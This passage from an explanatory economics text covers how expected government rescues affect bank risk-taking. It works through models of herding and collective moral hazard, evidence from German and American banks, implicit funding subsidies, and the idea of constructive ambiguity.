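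Cheap funding can change a firm's behaviour even if it holds the same kinds of assets. A protected bank that regulators bar from buying risky assets can still offer cheaper loans than its rivals and grow at their expense. Protection gives the bank a reason to expand if it makes each additional dollar of borrowing cheaper, but a fixed benefit only makes the owners richer. *The Subsidy Provided by the Federal Safety Net*, a Federal Reserve paper on American banks, treats this distinction between fixed and marginal costs as central to measuring the subsidy. It also reports that companies owning banks had tended to move activities into the bank or its subsidiaries, as one would expect if the bank could borrow more cheaply than the rest of the group.

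If the authority protects only systemic firms, firms have a reason to become systemic. The simplest way is to grow, often by merging. Penas and Unal, cited in *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), found that bondholders gained from bank mergers largely because the merged bank became too big to fail and could borrow more cheaply. In Chari and Kehoe's model, firms borrow too much because they ignore their own effect on bailouts. A firm that understands this effect may grow in order to increase it.

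A firm can also make its failure more dangerous by connecting itself to others. Farhi and Tirole include the insurer AIG and the large investment banks among the institutions that authorities are most tempted to rescue. These firms had ties to big retail banks through transactions that outsiders could not easily follow. Such ties can serve ordinary business purposes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm also wants the protection they bring.

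### Why banks may choose to fail together

A small bank with few connections can also become hard to close if it fails at the same time as many others. Acharya and Yorulmazer call this the "too many to fail" problem. They study two banks of equal size, each of which lends to one of two industries. The banks succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and their failures are independent if they choose different ones. Each bank has the same chance of failing in both cases.

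When only one bank fails, the other can buy it. The survivor runs banking assets better than outside investors would but only has to match what they would pay, so it makes a profit. The regulator favors the sale because the assets stay in skilled hands and the proceeds help repay insured depositors. When both banks fail, only outsiders can buy the assets, and they would waste some of their value. The regulator then rescues both banks if that waste would exceed the cost of giving up the sale proceeds.

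Before lending, then, each bank compares two possible gains. Let q be each bank's chance of failing, B what its owners keep after a rescue, and S the profit from buying a failed rival. Choosing the same industry as the other bank changes the owners' expected gain by

q(1 − q)(B − S).

Suppose q is 10%, B is 6 and S is 4. The owners gain only 0.18 by copying the other bank, but the chance that both banks fail rises from 1% to 10%. An examiner who looked at each bank separately would see no change, since each still has a 10% chance of failing.

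The regulator could make herding unprofitable by taking a large enough share of each rescued bank to push B below 4. But Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that owners who keep too small a share will run the bank badly for their own benefit. If owners need to keep at least 5 to run a bank well, the regulator cannot make herding unprofitable without causing the rescued banks to be run badly. They therefore expect more herding in countries with weak bank governance, where owners need a larger stake.

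Threatening to sell both banks to outsiders would also keep them from taking the same risks. If the banks rarely fail, a regulator that could commit to this threat would want to, because it would seldom have to carry it out. But once both have failed, it prefers to rescue them, for the reasons in the previous section.

When banks differ in size, the small bank has more reason to copy the large one than the reverse. The large bank can buy a failed small bank, and the regulator will rescue the large bank whether or not the small one has failed too, so the large bank does better by investing in a different industry. The small bank cannot afford to buy the large one and is rescued only if both fail, so it does better by investing in the same industry. No pair of fixed choices suits both banks, so in equilibrium each picks an industry at random.

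Banks that lend to the same industry also compete for the same borrowers, which cuts their profits and discourages herding. Acharya and Yorulmazer reply that banks can share risks without competing so directly, by joining large syndicated loans or betting on the same movements in interest rates and mortgages. Managers may also copy each other because a loss that everyone suffers harms their careers less, so similar lending does not prove that banks are hoping for a rescue.

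### Collective moral hazard

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, banks choose which risks to share but not how much risk to take. Farhi and Tirole let them choose both. Their banks can use short-term debt to fund more long-term projects, which earns more in normal times, or keep some cash in case the projects need more money later. In a crisis, a bank without cash must borrow again or abandon its projects.

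The central bank can help troubled banks by making borrowing cheaper for everyone. But cheap credit also funds worthless projects elsewhere and encourages more risky borrowing later, and this harm is about the same however many banks need help. The policy would therefore make no sense for one troubled bank, but it may be worthwhile when most of the banking system is in trouble.

Suppose there are a hundred banks. Cheap credit costs society 300 in total, and each bank it saves is worth 5, so the central bank provides it only if more than 60 banks are short of cash. A bank that keeps no cash reserve earns an extra 1 a year. A crisis comes one year in ten, and a bank without cash then loses 20 if the central bank doesn't step in and loses nothing if it does.

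If a bank expects the others to keep reserves, going without one would earn it 1 and cost it 2 on average, so it keeps a reserve. If it expects the others to go without, it knows the central bank will act, so a reserve only costs it money. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. When everyone expects the central bank to be tough, banks keep reserves and nobody needs a rescue. When everyone expects it to be soft, banks go without reserves, and being soft becomes its best choice in a crisis. Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." They find that society does best when everyone expects toughness, but bankers do best when everyone expects a rescue.

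The argument depends on three conditions. Banks must be unable to borrow against the full future value of their projects, or they could raise money in a crisis without help. The authority must be unable to commit itself in advance. And its help must reach everyone, because if it could save a single bank cheaply, that bank could expect a rescue even if no others were in trouble.

The third condition looks the weakest, since governments can give money to particular banks. Farhi and Tirole also allow for direct payments, but assume that the authority cannot tell which banks are in distress. Payments then go partly to banks that do not need them, whereas cheap credit mainly attracts banks that need to borrow. The best policy always includes cheap credit, and adds direct payments only when the crisis has hit a large share of banks. So each bank still has more reason to take risk when the others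 do.

Banks in Farhi and Tirole's model also choose when to fail, and they all choose the same moment because borrowing is cheapest when everyone is in trouble. Ordinary finance theory predicts the opposite, since an investment that pays off when others are failing is especially valuable. The result is so strong partly because Farhi and Tirole assume that a healthy bank has no advantage in running a failed one. This assumption removes the profit from buying failed rivals, which gives banks a reason not to fail together in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model.

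Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in Farhi and Tirole's model, because a hundred small banks without cash put as much pressure on the central bank as ten large ones. Breaking them up would help if large banks' failures did more damage for their size than small banks' failures, or attracted more political attention. Farhi and Tirole instead recommend limiting short-term debt, so that banks can survive a crisis without help and the central bank has no reason to intervene.

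Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, question two of the model's other assumptions: that the authority knows at once whether a crisis is general, and that all the banks get into trouble at the same moment. If banks get into trouble one after another, the authority may let the first one fail while it learns whether the crisis is general. Each bank then tries to be slightly safer than the rest to avoid being first.

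A very large bank can weaken this competition to avoid failing first. The authority would have to rescue it anyway, so the bank has no reason to be careful. Smaller banks can then take almost as much risk as the large one without being the first to fail. Nosal and Ordoñez call large banks "shields" for the smaller ones. In their model, the small banks borrow more and become riskier. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the small bank also wants to follow the large one, but only into the same industry, which doesn't make it more likely to fail.

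### How a rescue can make a firm more careful

All these models concern what owners gain from risk, but owners can also lose future profits if the firm closes. These expected profits are called the firm's franchise value, or charter value for a bank, after the charter that licenses it to operate. Even a full guarantee of a bank's debts does not protect these profits if the authority closes the bank.

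In the put-option example, owners with guaranteed debt expect 17.5 from the risky assets and 8 from the safe ones. Suppose they also lose a charter worth V if the bank fails, which happens half the time with the risky assets. Choosing the risky assets then means an expected loss of V/2, so the owners choose the safe ones if V is more than 19. If new competitors cut the value of the charter from 25 to 15, the owners would switch to the risky assets, even though the guarantee had not changed.

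Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that greater competition had reduced banks' charter values, so they bought riskier assets and held less capital. He used this argument to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that banks facing less competition for deposits take less credit risk.

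Charter value restrains owners only if they lose the charter when the bank fails. If the authority keeps the failed bank open under the same owners, they keep the charter. In the example, owners with a charter worth 25 would stay careful only if they thought the chance of such a rescue was below 24%. A rescue that pays depositors and closes the bank encourages much less risk-taking than one that also saves the owners, as the FDIC's rescue of Unity Bank unintentionally did.

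But an expected rescue can raise the value of a bank's charter. Suppose another bank earns 10 a year until it fails. Each year it has a 5% chance of failing through its own mistakes and a 5% chance of failing in a general crisis, however careful it is. It can expect to last ten years, so its future earnings are worth 100, ignoring interest. If the authority promises to rescue it only in general crises, it can expect to last twenty years, and its future earnings are worth 200.

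The owners might be offered a gamble that pays 15 but raises this year's chance of failing through their own mistakes by ten percentage points. The gamble costs them 10 in lost future profits without the promise of a rescue and 20 with it, so the promise makes them refuse. Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003), in *Bank bailouts*, call this the value effect. They show that it can outweigh moral hazard if the central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only when the economy as a whole is doing badly.

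Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, reach a similar result for banks that can cause each other to fail. Suppose being careful costs a bank 2 and raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points, and success is worth 20. Care is then worth 3, so the bank is careful. But if there is a 40% chance that another bank's collapse will ruin it anyway, care is worth only 1.8, less than it costs, and the bank stops being careful. A rescue that protects it from the other bank's collapse makes care worthwhile again.

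The rescue must not also reward the bank for its own failures. If the owners received 8 whenever their own loans went bad, care would again be worth only 1.8, which is 15% of the remaining 12. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski conclude that the best policy may be to make rescues less generous to owners, without making them harder to carry out.

### What decides the balance

Cordella and Levy Yeyati, like Farhi and Tirole, study rescues that come in general crises, but the two papers reach opposite conclusions about how banks respond because they differ over whether banks can influence when they fail. In the last example, the promise worked because the gamble raised the bank's chance of failing alone. If the gamble raised the chance of failing only in general crises, the bank would bear none of the gamble's losses. A promise limited to general crises therefore makes banks more careful about risks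 peculiar to them and less careful about risks they share with other banks, such as falling house prices or a sudden loss of short-term funding.

The balance also depends on whether a bank can choose how much to borrow. A guarantee can improve a bank's behaviour if its lenders cannot see what it is doing. Suppose a bank needs 100 for a project and its owners have 15. A careful strategy returns 130 with a 90% chance, a risky one returns 135 with an 80% chance, and either returns nothing if it fails. The owners choose the careful strategy only if the bank owes 90 or less.

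Without a guarantee, lenders who trusted the owners to be careful would still need about 94 back for their 85, since they would lose everything 10% of the time. Owners who owed 94 would take the risk, so lenders expect them to take it and require about 106. With a guarantee, lenders require only 85, and the owners are careful. The project's average return rises from 108 to 117, although taxpayers lose 8.5 on average.

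This benefit disappears if the owners can choose how much of their own money to put in. With a guarantee, they do better by borrowing 95, putting in 5 and taking the risk, for an average profit of 27 instead of 25.5. Taxpayers then expect to lose 19. Without a guarantee, the owners would want to find another 4, to owe no more than 90 and persuade lenders that they will be careful. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez prove more generally that when banks choose their own capital, guarantees always lead them to borrow more and take more risk. When regulation limits how much banks can borrow, a guarantee can increase or reduce risk-taking, depending on how strict the limit is, how much banks earn on their lending, and how badly owners' interests conflict with everyone else's.

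The franchise-value effect is strongest in healthy, profitable firms with little competition, because they have the most to lose. It weakens as losses build up and owners begin to doubt that the firm will stay profitable for many more years. In the put-option example, a bank with a charter worth 25 chose the safe assets despite its guarantee. If bad loans cut the charter's value to 10, the owners would expect 12.5 from the risky assets, after allowing for the possible loss of the charter, and 8 from the safe ones. They would then choose the risky assets, and they would also have less of their own money to lose than before.

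## Evidence on rescue expectations and risk-taking at banks

In theory, a bank that expects a rescue could take more risk because its guaranteed debt is cheap, or less because it has a valuable charter to lose. Comparing rescued banks with other banks doesn't show which effect is stronger, because authorities rescue only banks in trouble, and those banks will look reckless even if they were merely unlucky. Researchers need something that changes a bank's chance of rescue without otherwise changing how it behaves, and the best examples come from Germany.

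### Regional politics and German rescues

German banks belong to associations that run insurance funds. When a member is failing, its association can give it capital or arrange for a healthier bank to take it over. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, used the German central bank's records of both for all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, 8% of the banks were in distress, meaning they could not have survived without support. About three quarters of these received capital, and the rest merged.

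Dam and Koetter first estimated each bank's chance of receiving capital if it got into distress, using data on the bank and its region. Rescues were less likely around state elections, apparently because voters disliked them, and more likely in states where a large share of troubled banks had received capital the year before. They then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into distress more often, controlling for their size, their bad loans and the state of the regional economy.

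In an earlier version of *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), the estimated chance of rescue was 38% for a bank one standard deviation below the average and 89% for a bank one standard deviation above it. Moving from the lower figure to the higher raised a bank's yearly chance of distress from 6.2% to 9.9%, an increase of about 60%. The published version reports a rise from 6.6% to 9.4%, or about 42%.

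The method works only if the regional facts affect distress solely through the expected rescue, and this assumption is its weakest point. In two of the three branches of German banking, the associations that run the insurance funds also audit the banks. An association that rescues most of its troubled members may also be lax in supervising them, and lax supervision would cause more distress by itself. Politicians may also influence lending at the savings banks, which local governments own, but leaving out those banks made the estimated effect larger.

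Dam and Koetter's estimate of how rescue expectations affect risk-taking applies mostly to small cooperative banks, which belong to their own depositors. They found no significant effect at publicly incorporated banks, though these were only 4% of the sample. The rescue money also came from other banks, not from taxpayers. A manager hoping for a rescue may not care who pays, but banks that pay for each other's failures have a reason to monitor each other.

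Banks with a better chance of rescue also had more bad loans, a thinner cushion against insolvency and more exposure to changes in interest rates. Their core capital ratios did not differ significantly, although Dam and Koetter write that all their alternative measures confirm moral hazard.

Supervisors could reduce the effect. When they restricted a manager's responsibilities or blocked an appointment, the chance of distress fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Fines reduced it by somewhat less, and warnings, which supervisors used often, made no difference to moral hazard. With other measures of risk, acting against managers no longer helped, but fines still did on most of them.

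### Savings banks without their guarantee

Until 2001, a public guarantee covered the debts of Germany's savings banks. Private banks complained that it gave their rivals cheap funding, and after a legal challenge under the EU's anti-subsidy rules, the savings banks lost the guarantee in stages. Debts from before 18 July 2001 kept the guarantee. It covered debts issued over the next four years only if they fell due by the end of 2015, and it did not cover debts issued after July 2005.

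The guarantee's removal had nothing to do with a banking crisis, so it is a good test of how the guarantee affected risk-taking. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012) studied the accounts of 87,702 business borrowers from 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006. They rated each borrower with a Z-score, a weighted sum of five financial ratios that is higher for safer firms. After the guarantee ended, the average score rose by 7.7% and the average loan shrank by 17.5%.

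The remaining customers were safer, yet they paid 88 basis points (0.88 percentage points) more interest. That figure is less reliable than the others because the increase was only 46 basis points in another draft of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, while the changes in scores and loan sizes were almost the same.

Most of the improvement came from stricter treatment of new customers, whose average score rose by 0.49, compared with 0.13 for existing ones. Banks that had lent to the riskiest firms under the guarantee also changed the most, as moral hazard predicts, although banks selected for unusually risky past lending would probably have moved back towards the average anyway.

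Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler also compared the savings banks with 877 German banks that had never had the guarantee, using a measure of how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its equity. On a logarithmic scale, the savings banks improved from 3.18 to 3.68, while the other banks fell from 4.26 to 3.62. More than half of the savings banks' relative improvement therefore came from the other banks getting worse.

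Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which could explain why the other banks got worse. But they also lent more after 2001, and may have taken on some of the risky customers the savings banks had turned away. If so, removing the guarantee moved some of the risk to them, and the comparison exaggerates how much risk it removed.

The bond evidence is also less convincing than it looks. In the twelve weeks after the decision, savings banks' bonds yielded an average of 51 basis points more than government debt, up from 45, while the spread on other banks' bonds hardly changed. But the sample includes only bonds that had already traded for twelve weeks before the decision. Debt that old kept its guarantee, so the increase can't reflect the loss of the guarantee unless investors doubted that the state would honour it.

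The main weakness of Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler's study is that all the savings banks lost the guarantee on the same date, so anything else that changed for them around then could have affected the result. For example, regulators announced in December 2003 that riskier savings banks would pay more into their support fund, though the study found that lending had become safer before this announcement. The savings banks also kept the support fund, which could still rescue them, so the study measures only the effect of losing the legal guarantee.

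The same decision had a different effect on the Landesbanken, large wholesale banks owned partly by the savings banks. After the announcement, their credit ratings fell, their franchises lost value and their funding costs rose. Fischer, Hainz, Rocholl and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found that the Landesbanken then lent to riskier borrowers, especially those banks with the largest expected loss of franchise value.

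This is the charter-value effect. The Landesbanken had less to lose from failing, and for four years they could still borrow with a guarantee. The savings banks could too, but they behaved more carefully, perhaps because their local deposit business kept its value. They did not compete with each other, and deposit insurance still covered their customers.

### American banks approved and refused in 2008

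In October 2008 the US Treasury began its Capital Purchase Program, which invested $205 billion in 707 financial firms. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, read the public filings of 521 listed banks to find out which had applied and with what result. Of the 416 that applied, the Treasury approved 329, and 278 of those took the money.

After being approved for government aid, banks lent no more than banks that were refused it, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgage applicants who wanted to borrow a lot relative to their income rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to refused banks. They also bought more private mortgage securities and fewer Treasury bonds. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to refused banks, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%.

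Banks in the programme could look safer while becoming riskier because most of the shift towards riskier assets happened within broad asset classes that the capital rules treated alike. A regulator who looked only at capital ratios would have thought the programme was working. Duchin and Sosyura (2014) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*.

The 51 approved banks that never took the money became riskier by about as much as those that did, which suggests that neither the capital nor the conditions attached to it caused the change. Duchin and Sosyura think the approval itself mattered, because it suggested that the government would protect the bank again. The effect was stronger at larger banks. Approved banks mostly added risks that they shared with the whole economy, as Farhi and Tirole's model predicts.

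The study's main weakness is that the Treasury did not choose banks at random. It generally refused weak banks, which had other reasons to cut back. The share of risky mortgages rose at approved banks and fell at refused ones, so part of the gap comes from the decline at refused banks. Banks that turned down the money may have been unusually confident, which could also explain why they took more risk.

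Duchin and Sosyura tried to separate the effect of bailout approval from other differences between banks by matching banks in similar financial condition. They also used banks' connections to politicians on the House finance committees to predict approval, which helps only if connected banks would not have taken more risk than other banks anyway.

They also left out the 17 largest banks, which went through separate stress tests, but they report similar results with those banks included. According to Esade's *Risky business*, Del Viva and colleagues studied a longer period, from 1980 to 2014, and also concluded that bailouts had encouraged rescued banks to take risks.

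Rescues do not always lead banks to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura cite work by Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck on Germany, where the authorities forced capital on the weakest 7% of banks, which then took less risk. American banks learned from approval that the government thought them worth protecting, while German banks learned from the injection that they were in trouble and that supervisors were watching them.

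These results are consistent with Dam and Koetter's because the two studies measure risk-taking at different stages. A bank may take more risk while it only expects a rescue, then less once it has been rescued and has supervisors on site.

### Rivals of protected banks

The safety net can also encourage risk-taking at banks outside it, because competition from cheaply funded rivals can reduce the value of an unprotected bank's charter and give the bank less reason to be careful. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, looked for this effect in 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries.

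The credit agency Fitch rates how likely each bank is to receive outside support, and they turned these ratings into probabilities from 0 to 1. Publicly owned banks counted as 1, and private banks without a rating as 0. For each bank, they added up its rivals' market shares, weighted by each rival's probability of rescue. A bank whose rivals held 80% of the market and each had a 50% chance of rescue would score 40%.

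When this score rose by ten points, a bank's problem loans rose by 0.56 percentage points as a share of assets, compared with an average of 2.8%, and its equity fell by 1.1 percentage points. Controlling for bank type reduced the effect on problem loans to about 0.42 percentage points.

By contrast, a bank's own chance of rescue did not make it riskier. The published version (2011) reports one exception, for banks under outright public ownership.

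The study's largest weakness is that much of the variation is between countries in a single year. The overall score was zero in New Zealand, 28% in the United States and 87% in Finland, but these countries also differ in many other ways. The study controls for several of these differences, such as income, growth and deposit insurance, but not for everything that could affect how many bad loans a bank reports.

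The German experience also fits poorly with the idea that protected savings banks push their rivals into risk. If they did, the rivals should have become safer after 2001, yet the 877 other banks became riskier. The recession may have hidden the effect, but the evidence on rivals is still weaker than the large numbers make it appear.

### What lenders' prices reveal

The studies so far infer moral hazard from what banks did. Other economists infer the expected chance of rescue from what lenders charge. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel used a version of this idea as a second measure of rescue chances. Fitch rates many banks twice, once on their own strength and once including outside support. If a bank would default with probability d on its own and with probability t when support is included, then the implied chance of rescue is

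p = 1 − t/d.

If a bank has a 2% chance of default on its own and a 0.5% chance with support, its implied rescue probability is 75%.

Interest rates work in much the same way. If lenders lose a fraction L of their money when a bank defaults without a rescue, the extra interest they need to cover expected losses, called the credit spread, is roughly

d × L × (1 − p).

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of defaulting in a year without a rescue, and its lenders would then lose 60% of what they are owed. Lenders who expect no rescue need a spread of 1.2 percentage points to cover their expected losses, but those who put the chance of rescue at 75% need only 0.3. The 0.9-point difference is the implicit subsidy, worth $900 million a year to a bank with $100 billion of such debt. If the chance of default falls to 0.2%, the subsidy falls to 0.09 points, even though lenders still put the chance of rescue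 at 75%. A small subsidy in a calm year is therefore poor evidence that rescue expectations have gone away.

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, studied American bonds from 1990 to 2012. Riskier financial firms generally paid more to borrow, but lenders charged the very largest firms little extra for risk. They estimated that large firms' advantage in borrowing costs averaged about 30 basis points a year and exceeded 100 in 2009. The main difficulty with comparing firms by size is that large firms' bonds are easier to sell, which can also lower their borrowing costs. But the pattern did not appear among large firms outside finance, so size alone does not seem to explain it.

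The weak link between risk and borrowing costs matters more for moral hazard than the average subsidy, because it means a large bank could take more risk without its lenders charging it much more. However, the data stop in 2012, before most of the new rules on failing banks had taken effect.

In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, compared the borrowing costs of large and small American banks using 42 versions of its statistical model. Most versions showed that large banks had borrowed more cheaply during the crisis, but many showed the advantage shrinking or reversing by 2013. When the auditors set credit risk back to its crisis level, most versions showed the advantage returning. The formula predicts this pattern if lenders still expected a rescue but thought a failure unlikely.

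To avoid this problem, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used share prices and accounts to estimate how close each large American bank was to insolvency. They then compared what creditors charged at the same estimated risk before and after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. For the largest banks, creditors charged much more after the failure. Berndt and colleagues conclude that investors came to think a rescue much less likely.

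Their conclusion depends on reading the higher price as a lower chance of rescue. Investors would also charge more at the same apparent distance from insolvency if they had learned in 2008 not to trust banks' accounts. The estimate is still more useful than a simple comparison of borrowing costs, which can't separate a change in beliefs about rescue from a change in general financial conditions.

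The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, found in its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021) that the largest banks had become stronger and that their funding advantage had shrunk since the crisis, but not disappeared. Its estimates came from several countries and methods, and many things besides the reforms had changed since 2008, including interest rates and banks' own capital.

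The subsidy's current size is uncertain, but at the largest American banks it is probably well below its 2009 peak and above zero. The 2025 study gives good reason to think that these banks' lenders expect less protection than they did before 2008. However, these studies mostly describe the years before the March 2023 rescue of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, which was not among the largest banks. Any single estimate of the subsidy would depend heavily on how likely a crisis seemed at the time.

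### Gambling or honest mistakes

Banks can also take too much risk because their managers underestimate it. On this view, the bankers who bought mortgage securities before 2008 did not expect to need a rescue, so they were not counting on one.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined what the chief executives of nearly a hundred large American banks did with their own shares. The executives did not sell before the crisis and lost around $30 million each on average, so it is hard to believe that they knew how bad things were. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and possibly did worse.

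However, not everyone lost overall. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They lost a great deal when their firms collapsed but were still very rich.

Heavy losses would not rule out a gamble on rescue. The owners in the put-option example lose everything half the time, so a chief executive who made the same choice and was unlucky would look just like one who had made a mistake.

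Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, found a better test of whether people who worked on mortgage securities knew that house prices were too high. They compared the home purchases of 400 of these specialists with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries. If the specialists had known, they should have sold or waited to buy. On average they did neither between 2004 and 2006, and some groups were especially quick to buy a second home or a bigger one.

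A bank rescue would not compensate managers who overpaid for their houses, so these purchases are good evidence that the managers were sincerely optimistic. The purchases are less useful as evidence about the banks' decisions, because the sample consists of middle managers, who did not set their firms' overall risk. Large bonuses may also have led the managers to buy houses regardless of their views on prices. And a buyer who borrows most of the price can sometimes walk away from the mortgage, so the purchase may be less risky than it seems.

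| Observation | Would gambling on rescue explain it? | Would misjudged risk explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives kept their shares and lost heavily | Yes, if they took a good bet and lost | Yes |
| Mortgage specialists bought homes for themselves | No | Yes |
| Lenders charged banks little before 2007 | Yes | Yes, if lenders were also mistaken |
| Lenders charged for risk at small firms but not at the largest | Yes | Only if they were especially wrong about large firms |
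| Savings banks lent more carefully after losing a guarantee | Yes | No, unless their outlook changed at the same time |

The German evidence is the most useful because the guarantee changed while the managers and their customers stayed mostly the same. Other German banks went through the same recession and took more risk, so pessimism about the recession probably doesn't explain why savings banks took less. The American evidence is less clear because a bank might see the Treasury's approval as good news about its own health, and take more risk out of optimism rather than because it expects a second rescue.

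Expectations of rescue and mistaken optimism can both explain risk-taking at the same bank. Guaranteed lenders have little reason to question a manager's optimism, so a mistake can grow larger before anyone objects. A tougher promise not to bail out banks could make a manager who expects a rescue more careful, but it would not change the behavior of one who thinks house prices can't fall. A limit on borrowing would restrain both.

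### Direction, size and conditions

The evidence suggests that expecting a rescue makes many banks, but not all, less careful. Dam and Koetter and the savings bank study both find this, using different methods and sources of variation. Duchin and Sosyura's results are consistent with it, though the cause is less certain. However, the Landesbanken took more risk when their protection was about to end, and Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found no extra risk at protected private banks.

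The effect is moderate. Dam and Koetter estimate that cutting a bank's expected chance of rescue by ten percentage points would reduce its yearly chance of distress by about 0.7 points, from an average of 8%. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the distress would remain. A no-bailout promise that nobody fully believed would achieve even less.

Rescue expectations seem to increase risk-taking less where supervisors punish managers or fine the bank, and where the bank has a profitable franchise that it would lose by failing. Abruptly announcing the end of a guarantee while letting banks use it for several more years can increase risk-taking if the guarantee accounted for most of the franchise's value.

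The evidence is weakest for the largest banks, where it matters most. The best studies of behaviour cover small German banks, while the best evidence of a subsidy comes from the borrowing costs of the largest American ones. A very large bank with undemanding lenders has the motive and the means to take more risk. But no court ruling suddenly removed the largest banks' protection, so researchers can't say with similar confidence how much of the risk those banks took before 2008 came from expecting a rescue.

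## How uncertainty about rescue is meant to keep firms careful

An authority may be able to make people doubt that a rescue will come, even if nobody believes its refusals. Some central bankers have argued that this doubt is enough to keep banks careful. If they are right, the authority gets some of the benefit of a firm promise not to rescue banks without making one.

### From diplomacy to central banking

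The technique comes from diplomacy, where negotiators sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way. The Royal Gazette gives the example of UN Resolution 242, which in November 1967 required Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the drafters left out "the" before "territories", Israel could argue that it need not leave all of them. Henry Kissinger also used the technique in the Shanghai communiqué of 1972, which left the American position on "one China" vague.

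Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to failing banks when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 2 May 1990. He said discipline would be better if the authorities stayed ambiguous about what they would do, how and when, especially with large institutions. He acknowledged that financial markets dislike uncertainty, "but that is just the point". He also said that a "cookbook" for such cases did not exist and never would. Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan* reproduces part of the testimony.

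Corrigan gave two reasons for an authority to be vague about rescues. One is that uncertainty improves discipline, which would justify staying vague even when the authority knows exactly what it would do. The other is that nobody can write the rules in advance, so the authority is vague because it doesn't know what it would do. Constructive ambiguity in the strict sense covers only the first case, in which an authority could say more about whether, when or how it would rescue a firm but chooses not to, so that firms and their creditors allow for the possibility that there will be no rescue.

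Constructive ambiguity is also harder to use in banking than in diplomacy, because central bankers want owners and lenders to worry about the interpretation they like least, whereas diplomats want each side to settle on the one it prefers.

### What an authority can leave unclear

An authority can be vague about three things, and it need not be vague about all of them at once:

- whether a rescue will come at all;
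- the terms, meaning what owners, managers and creditors would lose in a rescue;
- the criteria, such as the firm's size, its debts or the state of the economy.

Under Bagehot's rule, the Bank of England was to lend at a high rate against good security, so the terms and criteria were clear. The American law of 1991 names the officials who must approve an exception for a failing bank, but a bank can't tell in advance which failures they would consider dangerous enough to justify one.

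An authority may prefer to rescue banks that held plenty of capital, but if it hides this criterion, the preference does not encourage banks to hold capital. In *Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and constructive ambiguity* (Freixas, 1999), the lender of last resort makes rescue depend on how much uninsured debt the failing bank has issued. Because rescues are costly, it follows a mixed strategy, rescuing a bank that meets the condition only with a certain probability. Freixas takes this as support for central bankers who want discretion over individual cases, but the banks in his model know the condition and are uncertain only about the outcome.

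### Why a chance of rescue can beat a refusal

In the earlier worked example, the owners lost 20 if the authority let their firm fail and 5 if it rescued the firm, and they were careful as long as they expected to lose at least 12.5. If p is the probability of rescue, they expect to lose

20 − 15p,

so they stay careful when p is at most one half. A failure then costs society 100 − 60p on average. The table gives society's expected cost per year for several values of p.

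| Chance of rescue | Owners expect to lose if the firm fails | Owners' choice | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Careful | 2.0 |
| 25% | 16.25 | Careful | 1.7 |
| 50% | 12.5 | Careful | 1.4 |
| 60% | 11 | Risky | 5.4 |
| 100% | 5 | Risky | 3.0 |

Keeping a promise never to rescue the firm costs 2.0, because its owners face a loss of 20 when 12.5 would be enough to keep them careful. The authority can therefore rescue the firm half the time, saving 60 with each rescue, without changing the owners' behaviour.

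Uncertainty about rescue is dangerous when owners put the chance just above one half. If they think it is 60%, they take the risk, and society does worse than if a rescue were certain, since the firm fails five times as often and two failures in five still cost 100. Owners act on their own estimate of the chance, whatever the authority intends. An authority that aims for exactly 50% gains 0.6 a year over a kept refusal if owners read it correctly. If they overestimate the chance, it loses 4.0, because the risky firm fails in 10% of years at an average cost of 70, less the extra profit of 1. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a misreading is below about 13%. An authority unsure how owners will judge the chance of rescue would do better to aim for 25%.

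Being vague about the terms of a rescue, rather than about whether it will happen, can keep owners careful without closing the firm. Suppose the authority always rescues the firm, and the owners think they are equally likely to lose 5 or 20. They expect to lose 12.5 and stay careful, and society's cost falls to 0.8 because the firm never closes. But a published loss of 12.5 would work just as well, unless owners especially dislike uncertainty. The hard part is imposing the loss, because rescued owners in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model need a large enough stake to run their banks well, and an authority worried about stigma may soften its terms during the crisis.

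### Randomising needs commitment too

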